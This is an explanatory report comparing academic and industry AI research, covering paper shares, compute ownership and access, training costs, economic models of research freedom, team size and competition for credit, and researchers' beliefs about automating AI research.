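The estimates adjust for the size of each conference, so a loss means fewer papers than expected at a conference of that size, not necessarily fewer than before. The paper gives the loss for universities ranked 201–300 as eight papers in one passage, but as 14 in both the introduction and the table of results.

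The top 50 universities gained nearly as much as the large technology companies, partly because they wrote many papers with companies. Joint company–university papers rose by about 41 per conference per year, while papers by companies alone rose by eight. When credit for joint papers is divided, the five groups of universities together lost about 13 papers per conference per year, and companies of all sizes gained 26. The total for universities is approximate because Ahmed and Wahed estimated each group separately.

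In their two main checks, they treated software engineering conferences as if deep learning had transformed them, and then pretended that the breakthrough had happened in 2009. Neither check found an effect, so a change across all of computer science, or a trend already under way, is unlikely to explain the shift. The checks can't rule out other changes that affected only AI after 2012, such as companies hiring professors. Some researchers may also have moved from other conferences to AI ones, which would distort the comparison. The university rankings and the list of companies date from 2018, so institutions that did well during the period were more likely to be in the top groups.

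Ahmed and Wahed attribute the shift largely to unequal access to computing power. Part of their evidence is an analysis of the papers' wording, which suggests that large technology companies published more on deep learning than universities did. This is direct evidence of what the companies worked on, but only indirect evidence of why other groups fell behind.

### Timing and the division of labour

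A group that finishes second but releases better software can collect more citations than the group that finished first, so citation counts don't measure timing. The age of the work that researchers cite is slightly more relevant. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers* reports an average reference age of 4.79 years for industry-funded papers, 4.92 years for papers with other funders and 5.03 years for unfunded papers. The largest difference is about three months, which could easily come from differences in topic.

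The study of knowledge proximity has better evidence on how quickly universities take up new methods. Zhao and colleagues compared the methods, tools, datasets and metrics named in academic and industry papers each year. The two sets became gradually more alike from 2000 and much more alike after 2018, when large language models trained on general text began to spread. Methods were then changing so fast that papers only three years apart had noticeably less in common. If universities had been adopting new methods several years after companies, their papers should have differed from industry papers of the same year, but the similarity was the highest of the whole period. This suggests that universities adopt methods soon after companies do, at least in groups that publish at the leading language conferences. However, using the same methods is much easier than matching the best results.

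The two sectors still did somewhat different work. In their novelty study, Zhao and colleagues found that industry papers combined datasets with other elements in more unusual ways, while academic papers combined tools and metrics more unusually. They attribute industry's strength to its access to larger collections of data. In the knowledge-proximity study, they also identified 642 papers that mention specialised hardware, such as GPUs, as a sign that the work needed a lot of computing power. Universities alone wrote 512 of them. These papers drew a smaller share of their references from academic work than other papers, even when compared with papers of similar size, reference-list length and year. University researchers doing compute-heavy work therefore relied more on company research.

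## Computing power, money and staff

Companies own most of the world's AI hardware. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a list for Epoch AI's data collection of about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Each had chips suited to training AI models and at least 1% of the speed of the fastest AI supercomputer at the time. Companies owned about 40% of the total capacity in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the rest had mixed ownership.

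The list covers only 10–20% of existing capacity. Governments publish more about their computers than companies do, so companies probably own most of the missing machines and a larger share of the total than the list shows. The public share also includes national laboratories, which own the largest public machines, so universities alone must have well under 15%. In March 2025 the fastest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was 22% as fast as xAI's Colossus. The speed of the fastest company machines had been growing 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the fastest public ones. At those rates, the ratio between them grows about eightfold in six years.

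Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, but they rent much of it to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures the compute each lab uses in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that many labs bought in 2023 and 2024. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. These are rough estimates, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

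According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest has little to do with research. Meta, for example, uses many of its GPUs to choose posts and advertisements. The labs also use a large part of their hardware to answer customers' requests, and OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and customers in 2025. The ownership figures therefore overstate how much compute companies have for research, but half of OpenAI's total is still about 870,000 H100s.

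### What a typical academic can use

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Some of the better-equipped could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Only 10% had access to H100s. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their hardware at three out of five or lower, and 41% said their cluster could not run one job across several machines. One respondent reported waiting two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer before conference deadlines.

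The survey also found that 85% had no budget for cloud computing, but this does not necessarily mean they were short of money, because a university that expects to keep its GPUs busy should buy them rather than rent. A machine with eight A100s, Nvidia's previous generation of data-centre chip, cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

The 50 respondents were recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so they are not a representative sample, and about 60% were doctoral students. Two much larger studies give a similar figure, though. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted the hardware named in 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. Among the 2025 papers with usable information, the median set-up had the theoretical speed of four A100 GPUs.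 Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found a median of four GPUs in accepted papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024.

The typical company paper may not use much more hardware than the typical university paper. Hao and colleagues found no significant difference between the sectors. But Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), found that industry groups with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021 used hardware five times as powerful on average as other groups did. Both results can be true if a minority of company teams have very large set-ups, which raise the average but not the median. Besiroglu and colleagues found that about 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic teams. Neither study can measure the top of the range,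 because the largest company models often have no conference paper.

Papers are also an unreliable record of hardware. Only about one in six of the papers that Hao and colleagues collected gave the number of GPUs. They could compare that number with the first author's own account for 140 papers, and in 46% of cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper listed, sometimes for experiments left out of the final version.

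### What four GPUs can train

Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long it would take to train well-known models on this kind of hardware. For each model and set of GPUs, they timed a few training steps on random data and multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the original training run. To find the fastest settings, they tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving methods, such as dividing the model's data among the GPUs or recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them.

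The table gives the best times in days, with approximate hardware prices from September 2024. Pythia is a family of open language models, RoBERTa is an older language model, and ViT is an image model. The RTX 3090 is a chip for desktop computers.

| | 4 RTX 3090s | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of machine | $13,000 | $85,000 | $160,000 | $250,000 |
| ViT, 325 million parameters | 45 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
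| RoBERTa, 350 million | 266 | 100 | 50 | 23 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 77 | 32 |

The original training run for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues' figure of 18 days on four A100s comes to only 72 GPU-days.

The 18-day estimate is probably too optimistic. By Khandelwal and colleagues' numbers, training this model takes 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, and an A100 can do at most 3.1 × 10¹⁴ per second, so the four chips would have to run at about 98% of their theoretical maximum to finish in 18 days. Pilz and colleagues assume that large training runs reach about 40%, and at that rate the job would take 44 days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated 41 days with ordinary settings. Their times for the two larger Pythia models imply 70–80%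 of the maximum, which is also high.

A university group willing to wait 44 days could train a model with a billion parameters from scratch. Recent models would be much harder for it to train, because companies have increased the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. OLMo-1B, an open model of the same size, was trained on ten times as many tokens as Pythia, so four A100s would need at least six months to train it. Training the largest version of Llama 2 on four chips would take about 49 years. Universities can therefore run controlled experiments on small models, but a typical group cannot compete for any record that depends on training a large one. In the survey, 17% of respondents said that they trained models from scratch on large datasets, and all of those models had fewer than a billion parameters.

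### Money

Allen and Taufer report that median research spending in US computing departments with doctoral programmes rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. In the latest year, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending near the bottom hardly changed. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI. That would cover the research budgets of about 1,100 departments at the 90th percentile, and those budgets pay for all kinds of computing research, including salaries.

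University researchers also spend time getting money. In the 2025 financial year the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university computing research, kept its total funding steady but made about 20% fewer new grants. Its success rate fell from 26% to 19%, so an average grant now takes more than five proposals instead of about four. Professors write most of the failed proposals in working hours that no grant pays for. Comparisons that count a professor as one full-time researcher therefore understate how efficient university research is for the time spent on it.

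### Researchers and engineers

By 2020 most new AI PhDs were going to companies, which can offer hardware as well as high pay. According to Epoch AI, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered leading researchers enormous pay packages in late 2025 and promised that Meta's AI lab would have as much compute as any in the industry.

Comparing the sectors' efficiency is difficult because companies may attract the researchers who were already most productive. The best way to separate the employer's effect from the person's is to follow researchers who change sectors. Akcigit and colleagues did this and found that researchers who move to a company publish far fewer papers. These researchers presumably had more compute after the move, so the drop had other causes, such as company secrecy or a switch to product work. Papers per person are therefore a poor measure of how good company researchers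 are.

Universities also have few specialist engineers. A training run on hundreds of chips requires software to divide the model among them, and when a chip fails, an engineer often has to fix the problem by hand. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that this kind of engineering is a profession of its own, while doctoral research is usually done by one person or a small team. Students who learn these skills also leave when they graduate.

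Khandelwal and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much such expertise matters. On average, the best combination of memory-saving methods trained a model 2.3 times as fast as the median combination and 4.7 times as fast as the worst, so a group that chose its settings at random would typically get less than half as much work from the same GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues released software that searches for the best combination automatically in a few hours, which could replace some of that expertise. The software doesn't help with running hundreds of chips, because they tested only single machines with up to eight GPUs.

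### Whether resources explain output

Besiroglu and colleagues examined 650 notable models and classed a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Universities working alone made about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies working alone made 16 and universities working alone made one. Universities have largely stopped training the largest models, and lack of hardware is the obvious explanation.

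It is less clear that universities withdrew from whole topics. Besiroglu and colleagues tested this by counting words related to computing power, such as "GPU" and "large-scale", in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in such words in a subfield went with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers written by academic teams alone. For language modelling the fall was 2.8%.

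This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. Use of compute words grew 33% over the period in company abstracts, compared with 18% in academic ones. If companies entered a subfield because it had become profitable, the average number of compute words would rise and the academic-only share would fall, even if no university researcher left for lack of GPUs. The academic-only share also falls whenever a professor adds a company co-author. The effect is small: even if the pattern held for much larger changes, doubling the number of compute words would reduce the academic-only share by only about 17%.

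Ahmed and Wahed's comparison of conferences before and after AlexNet is better evidence of causation, but it measures the effect of deep learning as a whole rather than the effect of compute alone.

Chen and colleagues tested whether papers that use more hardware are cited more. They calculated each paper's GPU capacity by multiplying the number of GPUs in its largest set-up by the chip's top speed, and ranked its citations against those of papers on the same topic from the same year. Among 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, ten times as much GPU capacity was associated with a citation rank 3.5 places higher on a scale of 100. Adding capacity to the statistical model explained less than half a percent more of the variation in citation rank. With a second way of ranking citations, the difference was 1.3 places, which could be due to chance.

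The fifth of papers with the most GPU capacity had 84–90% of all the capacity and 27–32% of the citations. They would have had about 20% of the citations if hardware made no difference, so they had an advantage, but it was far from proportional to their hardware. Part of the advantage probably comes from the people, since teams with more GPUs also tend to have better-known authors. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for authors' earlier citations, the team's experience and the institution, the estimate for a slightly smaller set of papers fell from 3.1 places to 2.7.

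Hao and colleagues found a similar weak link between citations and the number of GPUs, and a stronger link between citations and total GPU speed. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, studied scientists in all fields who use foundation models, and found that papers using a model with ten times as many parameters had about 1.2 times as many citations. None of these studies can rule out that groups get more hardware because they are already successful.

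These studies also share a problem that could hide a real effect of compute. Almost all the papers they examined had been accepted at a leading conference or journal. A project that a group lacked the GPUs to finish usually produces no paper, so it is missing from the data. Hao and colleagues partly checked for this with papers that had been rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, another leading AI conference. The rejected papers had used somewhat less hardware on average, but the accepted and rejected groups were very similar. The check cannot include projects that nobody started because they were too expensive.

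The studies suggest that compute matters a great deal for making the largest models but fairly little for writing a well-cited paper, which matches the counts of models and papers.

### Public computing programmes

Governments have tried to narrow the gap by giving academics access to shared machines. According to Allen and Taufer, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States supported about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states in its first two and a half years. An older NSF programme, ACCESS, has served more than 2,000 institutions. Its users range from beginners with small, quickly approved requests to teams that compete for large allocations.

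Most of this help goes to universities that already have the most. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive class of American university, were 71% of the people using the national machines and took up about three-quarters of the computing time. The award that pays for ACCESS ends in 2027. In September 2026 the NSF gave $35 million to set up a permanent operations centre for NAIRR, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. That sum would buy fewer than 1,200 H100s at $30,000 each.

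Other countries rely more on university or national clusters. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) counts 87 clusters at German universities and colleges. Fourteen of them were among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in November 2025, but only five of those were built mainly around GPUs. The ranking tests high-precision arithmetic, which is a poor guide to AI training. Australian institutions have an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). With about one GPU for every three users, a researcher can use four at a time only when others are not using theirs.

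Switzerland is unusually well equipped. One respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey mentioned a national initiative, SwissAI, that was about to give the country's universities 10,000 H100s between them. That is thousands of times what a typical academic can use, but less than 1% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

Figures for teams and chips measure access, and it is harder to find out what the access produced. In one example from Besiroglu and colleagues, the largest model that an academic-led team had trained on unlabelled data at the time of their study was ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. The team could not have trained it on a few GPUs and used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Even so, the training used less than 1% of the compute behind the largest company model.

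### Output per GPU and per researcher

The comparison between academic and industry labs depends heavily on the choice of input. Hao and colleagues assigned each foundation-model paper to its senior author's sector and counted 4,851 academic papers and 1,425 industry papers. The table below divides these counts by each sector's share of supercomputer capacity in 2025, from Pilz and colleagues' list, and then by an invented number of researchers.

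| | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation-model papers, 2022–2024 | 4,851 | 1,425 |
| Share of supercomputer capacity | 15% | 80% |
| Papers per percentage point of capacity | 323 | 18 |
| Researchers (invented) | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| Papers per researcher | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Academia is about 18 times as efficient as industry in its use of compute, while industry is about 1.5 times as efficient as academia in its use of people. The first result would probably hold with better data. If only half of the companies' capacity was for research, academia would still be nine times as efficient, and excluding government laboratories' machines from the academic total would increase its advantage.

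The second result depends entirely on the invented numbers. Academia has 3.4 times as many papers as industry, so industry comes out ahead only if academia has more than 3.4 times as many researchers. Maganur and Kejriwal's data on AI preprints imply about 2.3 academic authors for each industry author, which would put academia ahead on this measure too. However, the ratio for foundation models could be quite different, and would also depend on whether a doctoral student counts as a full researcher.

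The ranking can also reverse when output is measured in notable models. In 2025 companies made 87 and universities made one. Companies would be behind per person only if they had more than 87 times as many researchers, which they don't. Per unit of compute, companies lead by about 16 to one if academia has 15% of capacity. But universities alone have much less than 15%, and if their share is below about 0.9%, their single model puts them ahead. This ranking is fragile, since a second model would double academia's efficiency.

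Money would be a better common measure, because it covers both chips and salaries. Using it would probably reduce industry's advantage per person, since companies pay their researchers more. But companies rarely publish what a particular paper or model cost in staff time, so outsiders can make this calculation for very few projects.

### What an extra GPU would add

Even if universities write 18 times as many papers per unit of compute, moving GPUs from companies to universities would not necessarily produce many more papers. The calculation gives the average output of the GPUs that universities already have. The effect of an extra GPU, which economists call the marginal output, can be much smaller or larger.

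Chen and colleagues' estimate shows how the gain from an extra GPU can be smaller than the average per GPU. A paper at the 50th percentile for citations that used four GPUs averages 12.5 percentile points per GPU. If ten times as many GPUs raise a paper by 3.5 points, the 36 extra GPUs add about 0.1 points each, less than a hundredth of the average. Most of the paper's value came from the idea, the data and the researchers' work, but dividing by GPUs attributes all of it to them. The estimate is only a correlation, so the true gain could be higher or lower.

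An extra GPU can also be worth more than the average one. For example, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model is too large to train on one A100, even with every memory-saving method. The table uses training times from Khandelwal and colleagues to calculate how many training runs a group could complete in a year.

| A100s | Days per run | Runs per year | Runs per GPU | Runs per extra GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
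| 1 | impossible | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 488 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 170 | 2.1 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 77 | 4.7 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

At every step the extra GPUs add more than the average, because the additional memory lets the group use faster methods. A company with 100,000 GPUs is far past this point, so one more chip would make almost no difference. A university group with one GPU would gain a great deal from a second if it wanted to train this model, but nothing if it was short of students or ideas.

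The dissatisfaction in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey suggests that many academic groups are short of hardware, but people will usually accept more equipment when it is free. A lottery would provide better evidence. If a public programme such as NAIRR had more good applications than it could support, it could choose among them at random and compare what the winners and losers produced over the next few years. The difference would show how much extra compute helps academic groups, separately from the quality of the groups that usually get it.

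## Team structure and incentives in theory and across science

Even with the same hardware and budget as a company, a university would run its research differently, because a company can tell its researchers what to work on and a university mostly can't. Economists have modelled that difference, and other researchers have measured how team size and competition for credit affect scientific work. Little of their evidence comes from deep learning, so it can only suggest where each sector should be faster.

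### A model of freedom and direction

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, asked when a line of research should move from a university to a company. In their model, a project has several stages and produces something of value V, such as a new drug, only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, scientists can follow a practical strategy, which completes the stage with probability p, or an alternative that never completes it. They learn which they prefer only after studying the problem. All the scientists at a given stage have the same preference, and they prefer the practical strategy with probability α.

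A university pays a scientist R, the wage they could earn in another profession, and lets them choose their research strategy. A company requires the practical strategy, which the scientist dislikes with probability 1 − α. Following a disliked strategy is as bad for the scientist as losing z in pay, so the company has to offer R + (1 − α)z. The company's scientist then succeeds with probability p. The university's scientist succeeds with probability αp, because they choose the practical strategy only with probability α.

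At the last stage, the expected gain is pV − R − (1 − α)z for the company and αpV − R for the university. The company's gain minus the university's is (1 − α)(pV − z), so the company does better when pV is greater than z. At earlier stages, success brings only the chance to continue, whose value Aghion and colleagues call Π, so the company does better when pΠ is greater than z. Π is smaller at earlier stages because more stages could still fail and there are more wages to pay. Early stages therefore suit universities and late stages suit companies, even if some stages are much harder than others.

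For example, suppose a five-stage project would be worth $8 million, p is 50%, α is 80%, R is $50,000 and z is $500,000. The company's wage is then $50,000 + 20% × $500,000, or $150,000. The table works backwards from the last stage, and success at each stage is worth the better of the two results in the row above. Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

| Stage | Value of success | Company's expected gain | University's expected gain |
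|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,000 | 3,850 | 3,150 |
| 4 | 3,850 | 1,775 | 1,490 |
| 3 | 1,775 | 738 | 660 |
| 2 | 738 | 219 | 245 |
| 1 | 245 | −28 | 48 |

The university should do the first two stages and the company the last three. A company that had to do all five stages would expect to lose about $41,000, so it would not start.

If V rises, the company should take over earlier. This fits companies' move into deep learning as it became commercially valuable, although cheaper computing or the hiring of professors could also explain that move.

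### Equal people or equal money

The model compares expected gains, but it can easily be extended to compare speed. If each attempt at a stage takes a year and a team can try again after a failure, the company's scientist in the example needs two years per stage on average and the university's needs two and a half. With equal numbers of people, the company is faster at every stage, including the first, on which it would lose money.

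When a company and a university have equal budgets, which is more likely to succeed depends on the size of the budget. In a second version of the model, each scientist who follows the practical strategy has a separate chance of success. At the example's wages, $150,000 pays for one company scientist, with a 50% chance of success, or three university scientists, with a 70% chance. With $450,000, the company has an 88% chance and the university 80%. Hiring more people can't raise the university's chance above 80%, because 20% of the time none of its scientists wants to follow the practical strategy.

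Wages are the only cost in the model, but deep-learning research also needs chips, which cost universities and companies about the same. If each scientist needed $1 million of computing, the same budget would pay for only about 10% more people at a university than at a company, and most of the university's advantage in the small-budget case would disappear. Cheap, skilled labour therefore helps universities most in research that needs little compute.

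Aghion and colleagues give an example in which a company takes over an eight-stage project too soon. Moving the project to a company after one stage instead of three lowers the chance of eventual success from 7.8% to 4.4%. The company finds it worthwhile to hire only about two scientists for the second stage, which gives a 20% chance of completing it, compared with 50% at the university. The example exaggerates the university's advantage by assuming that academic scientists cost nothing, so a university can hire any number of them.

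### What the model leaves out

Aghion and colleagues also consider that the alternative strategy may sometimes lead to new lines of research. A company keeps its scientists on the original project because lines too far from a product aren't worth pursuing at the wages it pays. Universities should then produce a wider variety of follow-up ideas, and it makes sense to wait longer before handing a project over to a company. Aghion and colleagues call for tests of this prediction and offer only suggestive evidence for it. Of 49 venture-backed firms, only one changed its core business as it grew.

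Some evidence suggests that scientists accept less pay for more freedom. Aghion and colleagues cite Scott Stern's study of new biology PhDs with several job offers, which found pay differences of roughly 20–30%. But in deep learning, a researcher may have more freedom at a company. A professor can choose any question but may be unable to afford the experiment, while a company researcher with thousands of GPUs can run experiments that no university group can. The higher salaries at AI companies may therefore reflect competition for scarce skills more than compensation for lost freedom.

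Companies also vary in how much they direct their staff. 3M and Google, for example, reportedly let some employees spend a day a week on their own research. Aghion and colleagues explain this variation by adding to their model the effort a manager must spend learning enough about a project to give useful orders. That effort is worth more when the payoff is near. The model therefore predicts that company labs will give researchers the most freedom when products are distant, and less as products get closer.

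### Small and large teams

University groups are often small, so any advantage of small teams could offset their lack of direction. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They found that small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large teams developed existing ideas. They measured disruption with an index that is high when later papers cite a paper without citing its references. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, suggests in The Conversation's *Want disruptive research* that small teams take more chances because they have less money and fewer careers at stake.

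The disruption index can make larger teams look less disruptive than smaller ones because larger teams tend to write longer reference lists. Suppose that anyone who cites a paper has a 2% chance of also citing any given one of its references. If the paper has 10 references, about 18% of the papers that cite it will also cite at least one of them. If it has 40 references, about 55% will, so the longer list alone makes the paper look much less disruptive.

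Reference lists and teams have also both grown over the decades. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) found that the link between team size and disruption was very small and became positive for teams of eight or more. Lingfei Wu, who co-wrote the 2019 study, replied with two colleagues in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). They argued that critics had counted citations for only five years, while small teams' papers take longer to win recognition. Using the critics' own statistical models but counting citations over ten years or more, they again found that larger teams were less disruptive.

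Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran the range of statistical models they considered equally defensible. Larger teams consistently scored lower on disruption, but the difference was so small that Leibel and Bornmann doubted its practical importance.

The most serious challenge comes from *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026). Using about 47 million papers, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single-author papers, then recalculated the disruption index. After this change, larger teams scored higher with both two-year and thirty-year citation windows, so the length of the window can't explain the result. Deleting references also changes which earlier papers count as a paper's predecessors, so the exercise tests the index but doesn't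 measure what large teams do.

Huang and Xie also proposed a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. The average score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index ranks prize-winning and other celebrated papers above ordinary ones far more reliably than the old index, but it depends heavily on how often a paper is cited. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a reference but not the new paper. If 900 others cite only the new paper and 100 cite both, the score is 800 ÷ 2,000, or 0.4. If 90 cite only the new paper and 10 cite both, the score is 80 ÷ 1,100, or 0.07, although in both cases 90% of the papers that cite the new paper don't cite the reference. Celebrated papers have many citations, so the new index may partly measure popularity.

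Small teams therefore have no well-established advantage in originality, and any effect is probably too small to matter much in a comparison of sectors. Liang and colleagues found that industry AI papers scored higher on the old index despite having larger teams. A better argument for many small groups is that they spread risk. James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study, argues in *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* (UChicago News) that funders should back many smaller and largely disconnected efforts, because most will fail.

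### What competition for credit does

The model of Aghion and colleagues largely leaves out academics' desire to publish first. Two studies of structural biology, the field that works out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, measure the effects of this desire unusually well. Researchers deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records dates and objective measures of the structure's accuracy.

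*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) identifies 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams unknowingly solved the same structure at the same time. The archive keeps a new structure hidden until publication, usually for two to six months, so two teams can both deposit before either sees the other's work. The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner, or 44% of the pair's total. Scooped scientists' later work received 20% fewer citations, with a loss of 34% for novices and 16% for veterans.

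In a survey, 822 structural biologists overestimated the harm from being scooped, predicting that a scooped paper would lose 59% of its citations. They also put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, while the archive's records suggest about 3%.

In the companion study, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein tested whether this fear makes researchers hurry. They measured each structure's potential by predicting its citations from what was known about the protein beforehand. Structures with high potential (90th percentile) were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those with low potential (10th percentile). Teams finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, but the quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

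To check whether important proteins are simply harder to solve, Hill and Stein compared these teams with publicly funded structural-genomics groups, whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures and who published papers on 19% of them, compared with 83% for everyone else. Relative to these groups, competition shortened work on high-potential structures by more than four months and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. In a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists, those who imagined that a rival was probably working on the same project expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who imagined no rival. They also planned slightly fewer checks.

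So academic competition speeds up research, at some cost to its quality. But the structural-genomics groups deposited structures more than a year sooner on average than other teams did, partly because they usually wrote no paper. Their proteins were also somewhat smaller. Neither study compares universities with companies, because the other teams included both. They suggest that a team with a set mission can release results much sooner than teams that need a publication from each result.

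Hill and Stein extended the survey to thousands of researchers in other sciences, not including computer science, and mostly found the same effects. They expect competition to lower quality where researchers agree on which problems matter, lose a lot by finishing second, and need steady effort to produce good work. Deep-learning benchmarks meet the first two conditions. The third is less certain because a score on a well-designed benchmark is fairly easy to check. Haste may do more harm to the experiments that explain why a method works.

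### Students, authorship and large projects

Large projects fit poorly with how universities train and reward researchers. If ten doctoral students spend two years building one system, the resulting paper has one first author, or a few who share the position, and the other students have much less to show future employers. Students therefore have good reason to prefer separate projects, where each can lead a paper, even when the combined system would be a greater achievement. In the model, α is low for this kind of work. A company can reward contributors who aren't first authors with pay and promotion.

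Students also leave just as they become most useful. If a doctorate takes five years and a student needs the first to learn the group's methods, a fifth of all student time goes on learning them. Companies lose staff too, but they can hire experienced replacements. Turnover has little effect on a six-month project, but when a system takes several years to build, the people who understand it may leave while it is still in use or development.

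The same independence helps when nobody knows what will work. Suppose a problem has ten plausible approaches and only one is right. A company that tries two of them has a 20% chance of including the right one. If fifty university groups each choose an approach at random, the chance that at least one chooses correctly is 99.5%. Real groups follow fashions and depend on the same funders, so the true figure is lower, and a small group might choose the right approach but lack the resources to make it work.

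Universities have this advantage collectively. The first group to succeed may come from a university even though the average university group is slower than the average company lab.

### Beliefs about where AI is heading

Two groups with the same resources will choose different projects if they disagree about what will work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Nine were academics, seven worked at the companies with the most advanced models, and four had left such companies. The interviewers asked whether there was a clear path to AI that can do AI research.

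Most of the current company researchers thought so and expected steady improvement to be enough. The academics were more divided. Several saw major obstacles that would need new ideas, but there were exceptions, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

Participants offered several explanations. Company researchers had watched their own models improve and seen earlier objections fail, and their managers encouraged discussion of the subject. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one doctoral student said that people who raise such ideas risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Researchers who believe strongly in rapid progress tend to leave for company labs. Some sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress.

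The sample is too small and unrepresentative to show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some participants through personal contacts, and used a language model to sort the answers into categories. Opinions may also have changed since then. But the disagreement would affect research even if compute were shared equally. A lab that thinks a much larger model has a 50% chance of success will train one, while a group that thinks the chance is 5% will spend the same GPU-hours on something else. If the lab is right, it will get the result first because it made the better bet, and its lead will not show much about how efficiently either group works.

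Resources can also influence beliefs. Researchers who can't afford to train large models have a reason to hope that other approaches will work, and to build their expertise around them.

### Where each sector should be first

The theory predicts that companies will be first on problems with an agreed measure of success, a mostly known method and a large payoff within reach, especially if many people must work together on one system. Universities should be first when the goal is still unclear, experiments are cheap and any product is far away. They should also be first on questions that companies have little interest in answering, such as whether a popular method works for the reasons its inventors gave.

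Tracing where the components of today's systems came from can test the prediction about early ideas. If the theory is right, universities should have produced most of the older components, and companies' share should rise as the technology becomes more valuable. Protein structure prediction is a harder case because the field had an agreed score, which favours companies, but for a long time afterwards had no clear route to profit, which favours universities.

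These predictions are easy to adjust after the fact, since anyone can call a problem "early-stage" once a university has solved it. A fair test has to classify each problem by what researchers knew at the time, such as whether a benchmark or a product already existed. The theory would be in doubt if companies regularly produced the basic ideas long before they had any commercial use, or if university groups regularly beat companies with similar budgets to large, well-defined targets.

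## Publication dates and the time academic groups take to catch up

Testing these predictions requires knowing when each side got a result, but a result can have three dates: when it first worked inside the lab, when the lab announced it, and when other groups could reproduce it. These dates are close together for a university group that posts a preprint with its code soon after finishing. A company may announce a result months after it first worked, and other groups may never be able to reproduce it.

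### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives enough detail to date the first two steps for GPT-4. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022. It then had more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous behaviour and changed the model in response. It tested the launch version in-house on 10 March 2023 and released GPT-4 four days later. About seven months passed between the end of training and the announcement.

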